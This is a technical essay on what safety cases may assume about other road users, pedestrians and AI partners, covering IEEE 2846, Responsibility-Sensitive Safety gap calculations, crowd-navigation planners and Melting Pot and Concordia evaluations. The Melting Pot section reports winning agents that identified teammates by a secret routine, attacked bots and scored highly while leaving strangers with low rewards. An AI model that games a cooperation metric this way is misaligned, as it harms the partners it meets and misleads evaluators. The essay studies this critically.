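In April 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) released IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on what developers should assume about other road users. An overview from the working group behind the standard defines reasonably foreseeable as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). A driver braking hard for a dog clearly meets this definition. A car stopping dead because a boulder has just fallen in front of it is also technically possible, but someone has to decide whether the rate is credible.

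The overview describes seven scenarios, such as driving behind another vehicle, passing a cyclist or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each scenario, the working group listed the aspects of other road users' motion that could make them dangerous. When the automated car follows another vehicle, the only aspect listed is how hard that vehicle can brake. If there is also a car behind, the developer has to consider how fast it might accelerate, how weakly it might brake and how late its driver might respond. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed and how quickly the person can change direction. Behavior that breaks a traffic rule can still be within the bound. For example, the pedestrian may be crossing against the signal, or another driver may run a red light at a junction.

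The standard requires developers to consider a limit on each quantity but doesn't set the numbers, which can vary widely. The overview cites values from a companion literature review, where maximum pedestrian speeds range from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running, about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinter. A pedestrian 5 m from the car's lane would reach it in 2.8 seconds at the lower speed and 0.4 seconds at the higher.

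IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in the car's perception or prediction, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A safety case that cites the standard still needs evidence that the car will detect pedestrians.

In April 2025, IEEE (2025) published IEEE 3321, a recommended practice that offers guidance on the missing numbers. It covers how to choose values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and check them by examining how the car's safety model behaves with them. A developer might raise the limit on a pedestrian's speed once the person starts to run. The amendment IEEE 2846a followed in May 2026. According to the IEEE page for the original standard, it adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user.

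Companies have most of the influence over these documents. In a status report on the working group, IEEE (2026) lists eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and notes that regulators occasionally attend as observers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, had wanted regulation to set the numbers, because those numbers determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

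### A following distance, term by term

Their own model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), shows how much depends on one of these numbers. It turns the duty of care in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, into rules that a computer can check. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the automated car and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. The minimum safe gap is

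$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{ahead}}} \right]_+ .$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

- $v_r\rho$ is the distance the automated car covers at its present speed during its response time $\rho$. With a response time of 1 second, this is 30 m.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ is the extra distance if the car happens to be accelerating at the time. With $a$ = 2 m/s², it adds 1 m.
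- The third term is the car's braking distance from the speed it has then reached, 32 m/s. Here $b_{\text{own}}$ is the weakest braking the car can count on. At 5 m/s², the distance is 102.4 m.
- The last term is the distance the car in front covers while it brakes at its assumed maximum, $b_{\text{ahead}}$. The automated car can use that stretch of road too, so the formula subtracts it.

The plus sign after the bracket means a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms add up to 133.4 m, and the rest depends on the assumption about the other driver. The last column below gives the most cars one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept this gap.

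| Hardest braking by the car in front | Safe gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can stop instantly | 133.4 m | 4.4 | 780 |
| 10 m/s² | 88.4 m | 2.9 | 1,160 |
| 5 m/s² | 43.4 m | 1.4 | 2,230 |

IEEE's overview cites two regulatory precedents. It quotes a German regulation for automated vehicles as allowing the assumption that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². It also cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which classes any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver. The UN figure is the weaker precedent because it concerns the automated car's own braking, and ordinary cars on a dry road can brake much harder than 5 m/s².

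If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, an RSS car may accelerate at no more than $a$ during its response time, and must then brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car neither reverses nor brakes harder than $b_{\text{ahead}}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a computer-checked proof. An RSS car can check each neighboring car separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration, so each extra car adds only one more check, unlike in the aircraft game.

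Some researchers choose the numbers to match local custom. German drivers have a rule of thumb that the gap in meters should be half the speed in kilometers per hour, which is 54 m at 108 km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a study of dangerous situations in recorded motorway traffic, sets the following car's braking so that the RSS distance is close to this rule. Its settings give 53.4 m at the same speed. A car with these settings would fit in well on a German motorway, but matching custom is not evidence that the gap is safe.

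### Bounds from recorded traffic

The UN lane-keeping regulation prohibits automated systems from causing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions, but gives no number for either criterion. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023), from the Dutch research organization TNO, proposes a way to set a bound on what behavior by other road users is reasonably foreseeable. The developer first decides how often other road users may exceed the bound, for example once in 100 hours of driving, and then uses recorded traffic to estimate the bound that matches this rate.

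The researchers tried this on 63 hours of data from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove a 50 km route six times in a car with radars and a camera. The car in front slowed down 1,300 times, or about 21 times an hour. A bound that drivers exceed once in 100 hours must therefore cover all but one in about 2,060 of these events. The data contain fewer events than that, so the researchers had to extrapolate. They fitted a smooth curve to all the data and, separately, used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare large values, to fit a curve to the hardest tenth of the braking events.

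| Drivers exceed the bound | Smooth curve | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

De Gelder and Op den Camp did not calculate following distances from these figures. The figures are averages over each braking event, so the peaks were higher. In the RSS formula for the two cars at 30 m/s, a bound of 5.41 m/s² gives a gap of 50.2 m, and a bound of 3.36 m/s² gives a gap of zero, which can't be right.

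The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. If the other car brakes at 3.36 m/s², it stops in 133.9 m, slightly more than the 133.4 m the automated car needs, so the formula requires no gap. But the automated car starts braking later and brakes harder, so it would hit the other car while both were still moving. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies this problem and adds a check for the moment when the two speeds are equal. With this check, the required gap is 11.4 m. The same 63 hours of driving could therefore justify a gap of 50 m or 11 m at motorway speed, depending on the statistical method.

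A simpler approach is to use the largest recorded value as the bound. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal did this for several IEEE 2846 scenarios in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023), using almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 m/s². They had only three cases of pedestrians walking along the road ahead of a car, and they warn that the resulting bound may not be representative. I would extend the warning to the 2.01 m/s², since more data can raise a maximum but not lower it, and three hours on a campus may not include an emergency stop.

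Events at any such rate also add up across a fleet. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet a once-in-100-hours event 100 times a day. De Gelder and Op den Camp accept that a large deployment needs a much lower rate, and estimate that the hours of data must roughly match the interval between events, so developers would need about a billion hours of recordings for an event that happens once in a billion hours. For events that rare, physical limits, such as tire grip, are more useful than recordings.

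### Blame and safety

RSS aims to guarantee that an automated car never causes a crash. A passenger can be hurt just as badly in a crash that someone else caused, so "the car never causes a crash" and "the car is rarely in a crash" are different top-level claims. Evidence for the first may give little support for the second.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly answer this objection with another of their rules, that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even if the other driver is at fault. Germany's regulation on autonomous vehicles, reproduced on the traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon, similarly requires a car to avoid a collision whenever it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody else.

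The difficulty is that RSS decides whether a swerve will work by assuming that the other car will keep its present acceleration or keep braking until it stops. The car relies on this passive assumption just after the other driver has done something improper. If that driver notices the mistake and swerves back, the two cars may collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately limited the car's duty to avoid accidents, because a duty to avoid every possible accident could force it to drive very slowly.

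They also prove that if all cars obey the RSS rules, there are no collisions. Real traffic doesn't meet this condition. In recordings of German traffic, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time, and that roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. A safety case for an automated car on today's roads therefore needs an estimate of the crashes that other people will cause, as well as the RSS argument about the crashes the car itself could cause.

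The word "preventable" in the UN regulation raises a similar problem. The benchmark is a skilled and attentive human driver, whom de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated with an average response time of 0.92 seconds and a preferred gap of 1.2 seconds. When the car in front slowed by 85% at an average of 5 m/s², this driver would probably avoid a crash at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s. By that test, the crash at 30 m/s is not preventable, but that is because human drivers follow too closely. A 1.2-second gap is only 36 m at that speed, and a car that kept the 88.4 m gap would have had room to stop.

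### When a driver exceeds the bound

Suppose the automated car keeps the 43.4 m gap, which assumes the car in front brakes at no more than 5 m/s², and that car brakes at 10 m/s². In RSS's worst case, the automated car hits it at about 21 m/s (76 km/h). The outcome could be much better, because the formula also uses cautious assumptions about the automated car. If the automated car is not accelerating when the emergency begins and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with about 2 m to spare. A safety case can include this better outcome only if there is evidence that the car will be able to brake that hard, for instance on a wet road.

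A wider bound would remove the problem, but cars would have to leave much longer gaps. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that a car required never to hit the vehicle in front, anywhere, would have to assume the strongest braking of any vehicle in the world. Road conditions can lengthen the gap further. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking assumptions, and the results ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m. The longest gap is for an automated car on ice behind a car with excellent grip, and nobody would tolerate it on a dry summer day.

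Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own bounds, and have the car switch between them. They give the example of a street lined with parked cars. If the car assumed that a child was about to run out from behind every one, traffic would never move. Instead, it could drive slowly when children are nearby, and very slowly once a ball rolls into the road.

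The proof of safety then holds within each set of conditions, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right set. Developers can test that, which is an improvement. This approach helps less when conditions change during a maneuver, for example when the car in front brakes on dry road and the automated car meets ice a moment later.

### Drivers who know the car will yield

Other drivers may learn that an automated car always brakes for them and start to take advantage of this. Recordings of human drivers dealing only with each other can't show how often this will happen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly point out that a simulator can be accurate for one driving policy and wrong for the next, because the new policy may confuse people by doing something nobody modeled.

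A bound based on physics holds fairly well even when a driver brakes hard on purpose. Tires limit deliberate braking as much as panic braking, so a gap that allows for 10 m/s² covers both. A bound based on habit is much less reliable. Drivers may exceed 3.36 m/s² only once in 100 hours because they seldom have a reason to, but someone who wants to stage a crash for insurance money has a reason to brake harder.

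Drivers can also shorten the gap by cutting in. De Gelder and Op den Camp recorded 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. Suppose each one leaves the automated car 40 m behind a car that is also doing 30 m/s, a speed at which the formula requires 88.4 m. If the automated car slows to 28 m/s, the formula requires 74 m, and the gap reaches that length after 17 seconds. At 4.7 cut-ins an hour, the car spends about 80 seconds of every hour too close to the car in front. If drivers cut in four times as often because they know it will make room, that becomes more than five minutes. The passengers would hardly notice the delay of less than 2 seconds per cut-in, but they would be at risk from a sudden stop by the car in front for four times as long.

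One possible response is to make the car more assertive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a careful car can sometimes change lanes even if other drivers have to adjust, and they would let a car without priority merge at a junction as long as the oncoming car has room to stop. But they also hold that right of way is "given, not taken", so their car must give way to a driver who wrongly takes priority. At a busy junction, the automated car could therefore wait a long time while pushy drivers go first.

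## Robots among pedestrians: people who react

A robot crossing a busy room can get stuck, like an automated car that always gives way at a junction. A crowd has no lanes or rights of way, so people get through by adjusting to each other. A robot that expects nobody to adjust may find no way through.

### The frozen robot problem

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, when a crowd becomes too complex, a robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

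Suppose a robot plans to pass midway between two people who are 3 m apart and walking towards it. It predicts each person separately, and the standard deviation of each one's predicted sideways position grows by 0.3 m for every second it looks ahead. The chance that either person will be within 0.5 m of the robot's path is about 0.1% if the robot will pass them in 1 second, and about 30% if it will pass them in 5 seconds. A planner that accepts a risk of at most 1% would reject the path in the second case, and in a crowd it would reject the alternatives for the same reason.

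Better prediction helps in sparse crowds, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that it cannot solve the problem in general. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk, every extra person would take up more of the floor, so the best remaining path could only get worse, and at some density there would be none left. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder, for example, leave no gap for the robot, but they would probably move apart for someone coming the other way.

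The argument depends on the passive assumption, which is too pessimistic in a crowd and still doesn't guarantee safety. In one of Trautman's trials, a robot that planned for no cooperation from people steered so far away from them that it hit a wall.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

One alternative is to predict how people would respond to each path the robot might take. If the model predicts that everyone will make way, the robot can choose any path, as though it controlled the crowd. Trautman rejects this approach as obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

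His own method treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate prediction for everyone, including the robot. It then considers combinations of paths, and multiplies the probability of each combination by a factor for every pair at every moment:

$$1 - \alpha e^{-d^2/2h^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets how much room they need, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model penalizes closeness. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if they would be in the same place, 0.40 at distance $h$ and 0.99 at $3h$. The planner searches for the most probable combination, and the robot takes the first step of its own path. The process then repeats with new observations.

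Suppose a robot and a person approach each other head-on. The standard deviation of each one's sideways position and $h$ are both 0.8 m. Considering only the moment when they pass, the most probable outcome is that each moves aside by 0.59 m. If the robot assumed that the person would walk straight on, it would move aside by 0.94 m. The difference matters little in an empty corridor, but in a crowd the robot may not have room to move the extra 35 cm.

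### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested joint prediction on customers in a university cafeteria (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). The robot had to travel 6 m between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Customers had no script, although signs at the doors warned them about the robot. Customers had barely noticed an earlier version, so the team gave the robot a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

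Over about three months, the team completed 488 runs. They compared a planner that predicted each person separately with two joint planners, one of which allowed for several possible destinations per person. They also tested remote control by human operators and a stop-and-wait planner, which drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped when someone was in the way. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

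| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, same mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint, one destination each | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The joint planners did more of their runs in thin crowds, which makes their unadjusted results look better. The last column shows the results reweighted so that all three planners face the same mix of crowd densities. This shrinks the better joint planner's advantage from about threefold to twofold. The difference is still large, although that planner had fewer than ten runs at each of the highest densities.

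The difference arose partly because the planner with separate predictions tended to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. The stop-and-wait planner was never unsafe, but it could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square meter. Human operators did better than every autonomous planner.

The study is good evidence that the reactive assumption suits a cafeteria better than the passive one, but much weaker evidence that the robot was safe. An operator stayed within a few meters during every run, which probably affected how customers behaved, and even the best planner needed an emergency stop in about one run in five. Customers also had little reason to obstruct the robot, though one man still did, moving to stay in front of it as it turned on the spot to look for a clear path.

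### When others don't yield as expected

In the head-on example, the person might be looking at a phone and walk straight on. If the robot and the person are each 0.5 m wide, the robot that expected cooperation passes with 9 cm to spare, compared with 44 cm for the robot that expected none.

Trautman answers that the robot keeps watching. As the person keeps coming, the observations outweigh the model's prediction that the person will cooperate, and the robot goes around. This works if there is time. The cafeteria robot could stop from full speed in half a second, but a car at motorway speed needs several seconds, so it has to commit to an assumption about the other driver much earlier.

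People can also cooperate in a way the agent doesn't expect. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report an experiment with two AI drivers on a two-lane road as an ambulance approached from behind. Both were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model. The researchers trained one on American driving rules, which they took to require moving right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which they took to require moving left. Another model described the road scene to both, and each chose an action such as "move to right lane".

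The two drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training blocked it in 2 of 40. The trained drivers had the same goal and each followed a sensible rule, but one moved left and the other right, so neither lane was clear.

Hammond and colleagues caution that the simulation had no complex sensors or continuous control. The models are also old, and newer ones might recognize the conflict or communicate to resolve it. But the problem did not come from poor driving skill, and training each model more thoroughly on its own country's rules would not have fixed it. A safety case that makes the reactive assumption therefore needs not only evidence that counterparties mean well but also evidence about the conventions they follow, preferably from tests with partners trained elsewhere.

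### Widening the prediction when it fails

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, offer a compromise. Their robot makes narrow predictions while a person fits its model and wider ones when the person stops fitting it. The model assigns each possible step $u$ the probability

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(u')}},$$

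where $Q(u)$ is higher for steps that take the person more directly to an assumed goal. If $\beta$ is large, the person almost certainly takes the best step. If it is close to zero, all steps are about equally likely. Other researchers call $\beta$ the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model.

Suppose a person is 3 m from the goal and can step 1 m forward, back, left or right. Let $Q$ be minus the total distance the person would walk to the goal, which is 3 m after a step forward, 4.16 m after a step sideways and 5 m after a step back. The robot considers two values of $\beta$, 10 and 0.05, and starts with a probability of 50% for each. If the person steps forward, the probability of the confident value, 10, rises to 79%. If the person steps sideways, it falls below 0.01%, and the robot then gives all four directions almost equal probability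 for the next step.

The real system uses about ten values of $\beta$ and gives old observations less weight over time, so confidence can recover. The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. It also allows for the farthest the robot could stray from its planned path, which the researchers calculate with the reachability method used for aircraft.

The resulting guarantee covers the worst case for errors in the robot's own motion, but it is only probabilistic for the person's motion. The 1% figure is also optimistic, because the planner uses the highest risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole path. A path with a 1% risk at each of five separate moments could have a total risk of almost 5%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

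The method was tested on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone flying through the same space. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the adaptive drone generally kept farther away from them than drones with a fixed high or low $\beta$, and it also reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal that was missing from the model, the adaptive drone kept about the same distance as the fixed-$\beta$ drones but reached its own goal several seconds sooner.

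The recorded people could not respond to the drone, which matches the method's assumption that people do not react. In a crowd, that assumption could bring back the frozen robot problem. A person who steps aside to let the robot pass leaves the direct route, so the robot may lose confidence and widen its prediction just as the path clears. The method also gives little protection against deliberate deception, since someone can walk predictably until the robot is close and then turn into its path.

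Early versions were slow, and demonstrations involved at most two people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run the predictions on a graphics processor 125 times a second and demonstrate a robot moving among several people. Faster updates leave less time for a wrong prediction to cause harm. However, their example planner penalizes a position only when the chance of a collision reaches 10%, so a safety case could not simply reuse the 1% figure from 2018.

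### Measuring the errors

Another approach, conformal prediction, adds a margin to each prediction based on past errors. If 95% of earlier predictions were within 0.6 m of where the person went, the robot keeps 0.6 m clear of the predicted position. The basic method guarantees that about 95% of future errors will also be within 0.6 m, provided they resemble the earlier ones.

But the prediction errors may change when the robot's behavior does. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate how people would respond to the robot's plan, measure the prediction errors there, and use them to revise the plan. They repeat these steps because the new plan may change the errors again. This method better fits the assumption that people react to the robot, but the guarantee now depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

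*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) instead updates the error estimates as the robot moves and trains the robot to account for them. In familiar simulated crowds, the robot succeeded in 96.93% of runs. It also coped better than earlier methods when pedestrians changed speed, followed different rules or began to walk in groups. These tests are useful for a safety case because they break the assumption about pedestrians. However, the researchers chose the changes in advance and did not search for the most damaging one.

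### A planner with a worst-case override

A different compromise uses the reactive model to make progress and the adversarial assumption to check for danger. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, tried this on a simulated highway. It works as follows:

1. Before the drive, a computer tabulates a safety value for the automated car and one other car, using the same worst-case calculation as for two aircraft and looking 3 seconds ahead.
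2. Once a second, the planner predicts traffic with a model in which drivers respond to each other. It looks for a fast route, but prefers routes with high safety values.
3. Fifty times a second, a controller looks up the safety value for each nearby car. If all the values are comfortably high, it follows the plan.
4. If a value gets too low, the controller considers only steering and acceleration that would stop it from falling further, even in the worst case. Among these options, it picks the one closest to the plan.

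Each configuration drove for 20 episodes of 30 seconds among 100 other cars. The researchers deliberately rewarded the planner for speeding through dense traffic.

| Use of the safety value | Time at least 3 s from a collision | Mean speed | Time under override |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 28.1 m/s | 0% |
| In the planner only | 95.6% | 22.6 m/s | 0% |
| In the override only | 99.9% | 21.0 m/s | 63.2% |
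| In both | 99.9% | 22.0 m/s | 18.1% |

The time to collision assumes that both cars keep their current speed. Using the safety value in both the planner and the override was faster than using it in the override alone, because the planner avoided situations that would trigger the override.

The simulated drivers followed ordinary traffic models and never tried to cause a crash, so evidence that the override would stop an attacker has to come from the mathematics. It guarantees that the safety value won't fall as long as the car has an action that is safe with respect to every nearby car. A car surrounded by others may have no such action. The controller then picks the action that violates the limits least, and the guarantee no longer applies. The planner prefers safer routes, which makes this situation less likely but cannot rule it out.

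*CoCoNav* (2026) similarly splits robot navigation in crowds between a component that proposes paths and another that certifies them. The certification uses prediction errors that it recalibrates as the robot moves, instead of assuming the worst a pedestrian could do. This should let the robot move through denser crowds, but the guarantee is statistical and gives less protection against someone who wants to cause a collision.

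A worst-case override could not prevent all contact in a packed cafeteria. At one person per square meter, the nearest person is typically about half a meter away and could reach the robot in under 0.3 seconds at a fast walk, before the robot could stop. The developers could instead claim that the robot is too slow and light to injure anyone it bumps into. That claim would rest mostly on evidence about the robot's weight, speed and padding, and it would hold whether or not people made way.

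## Melting Pot and Concordia: tests with unfamiliar partners

The two AI drivers that blocked an ambulance would probably have done well in a test with copies of themselves. Testing them with partners trained elsewhere takes more work because someone has to build those partners. Melting Pot, a collection of simulated games from the AI company DeepMind, includes a large set of such partners. Concordia applies the same idea to agents based on language models.

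### How Melting Pot works

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car manufacturer that cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to drive safely in both cases, among people and competitors' cars that they did not encounter in training. Melting Pot tests for this ability in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring reward.

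Each test combines a game with a background population, a set of bots that the researchers trained in advance. Developers can train their agents in the game for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the bots until the test. In the game Clean Up, for example, players earn reward by eating fruit, which stops growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, but they earn nothing for cleaning the river. One of the bots cleans only when other players are cleaning, so an agent that waits for somebody else to start may have no fruit to eat.

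Leibo and colleagues call each combination of a game and a background population a scenario. Scenarios come in three modes:

- In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the bots, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the tested agents, which shows whether an agent can fit in with other players' conventions.
- In universalization mode, every player is a copy of the same tested agent, which exposes agents that rely on somebody else to do part of the work.

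The score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the bots' rewards. The researchers rescale it so that, roughly, an agent that acts at random gets 0 and an agent trained directly on that scenario gets 1.

This scale is only relative, which matters if a safety case cites the scores. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) warns that in the game Coins, random play loses so heavily that every trained agent appears to do well, although none learned to cooperate.

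### Good with familiar partners, poor with strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms on 21 games. They also trained "prosocial" versions, which learned from the group's average reward instead of their own. Some agents scored well with their training partners but much worse with the bots.

The game Stag Hunt shows how this can happen. Suppose two hunters who hunt stag together earn 4 points each, one who hunts hare earns 2, and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing. Agents that train together can learn to hunt stag every time and earn 4. But if three in five strangers hunt hare, the same agents average 1.6, less than the 2 they would earn by hunting hare. In Melting Pot's more complicated version, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but scored closer to random with the bots. Leibo and colleagues explain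 that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so bots that did not cooperate could exploit them.

Selfish training was not a general solution. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

Agapiou and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. In Collaborative Cooking, where players share the work of a kitchen, the trained agents scored close to random with unfamiliar partners, even though the partners weren't hostile. In one scenario, the random player outscored all of them because it stayed out of the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered.

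### A contest won by recognizing teammates

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that the researchers ran in 2023 on four of the games. The final round tested entries from 23 teams on 51 scenarios, with 80 episodes per scenario. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents, and the rules included ways for the agents to recognize each other. In Territory, players earn reward by claiming walls and can permanently eliminate each other. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team's agents started with a fixed routine of turning and firing a beam. They treated any neighbor that didn't perform the routine as a bot, and attacked bots that came within reach. In Clean Up, the agents lined up against a wall, and the two nearest the river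 went to clean it. Those two went back to eating once enough other players had started cleaning.

The organizers wanted to reward cooperation with strangers, but the score did not count how the strangers fared. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards. A video from the contest shows two tested agents killing the only bot and then sharing its territory. A safety case meant to protect the people an agent meets needs tests that measure how the agent's partners fare. Leibo and colleagues had already suggested this as a secondary measure.

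*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis, found that high-scoring entries did particularly well in scenarios that required none of the cooperative skills the organizers had listed. Some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favors. The evidence is somewhat limited, because some of the skills were required in only a few scenarios, but it fits with what the winner's rules did.

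According to the appendix, the 51 scenarios came from the same distribution as the practice scenarios, with changes such as the number of bots. For ten days before the final, teams could also see their scores on 12 of the 51 and adjust their entries. The final scores therefore probably overstate how well the entries would have done with a new kind of partner.

### Concordia: cooperation in words

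In Concordia, agents state in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest with five settings. In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit. In Labor Collective Action, workers can strike for higher wages. A strike helps everyone if enough workers join, but each striker gives up that day's pay. In State Formation, two villages threatened by raiders try to agree on an alliance and contribute to their common defense. The other two settings are a reality show and a group of friends choosing a pub.

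Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all required to use the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. The teams therefore competed on the code that managed the agent's memory and reasoning. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline agent. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios.

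The ranking also depended on the partners. The agent that came first in the main round finished last of six when the finalists played each other, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. These places are based on Elo ratings. Before the final, the leader was rated 24 points above the eventual winner, which on the usual Elo scale means it would come out ahead 53% of the time. In the final, it was rated 128 points below the winner, which lowers that figure to 32%. Elo ratings can be noisy, and three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth rather than last, but the same agent won under all of them.

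### Newer language models

Gemma 2 9B is far weaker than the models that companies deploy in late 2026, so its low scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. But Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that frontier agents also struggle to coordinate with independently developed partners, even in very simple games. They attribute this mainly to a limited understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about what the partner believes.

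Even copies of the same model do not always work well together. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies played games without communicating. In most types of two-player game, they beat the score expected from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In team games with three possible actions, most models scored below that level. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put ten copies of a model in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general ability did not predict cooperation, though eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

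Results are somewhat more encouraging in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself, o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Older agents trained by reinforcement learning usually did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies. Language models may have an advantage because they learned from similar human text, but this evidence is preliminary and comes from a single pair of models. Results can also vary a lot between pairings, as *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) found in another cooperative task.

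### What 300 encounters without a failure show

Suppose the packaging manufacturer tries out its purchasing agent in 300 negotiations, with counterparties drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and none of the negotiations fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

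The manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This kind of evidence is attractive because the manufacturer does not need to know what the partners want or how they choose their offers. But the bound holds only for partners drawn from the same population as those tested, and only if the encounters are independent.

Melting Pot and Concordia meet neither condition. Their designers chose the bots to cover a range of behavior rather than drawing them at random from the partners a deployed agent would meet. The episodes also aren't independent. The Melting Pot final had 51 scenarios with 80 episodes each. If all 4,080 episodes were independent, an agent that passed every one would have an upper bound of 0.07% on its failure rate. But 80 episodes with the same bots are closer to one test than to 80. If each scenario counts once, the bound is 5.7% for Melting Pot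 and would be 19% for the 14 scenarios in Concordia's main round.

Even a perfect random sample can miss hostile counterparties if they are rare. If one counterparty in 1,000 is hostile, the chance that 300 encounters include none is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%. The manufacturer would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of meeting at least one.

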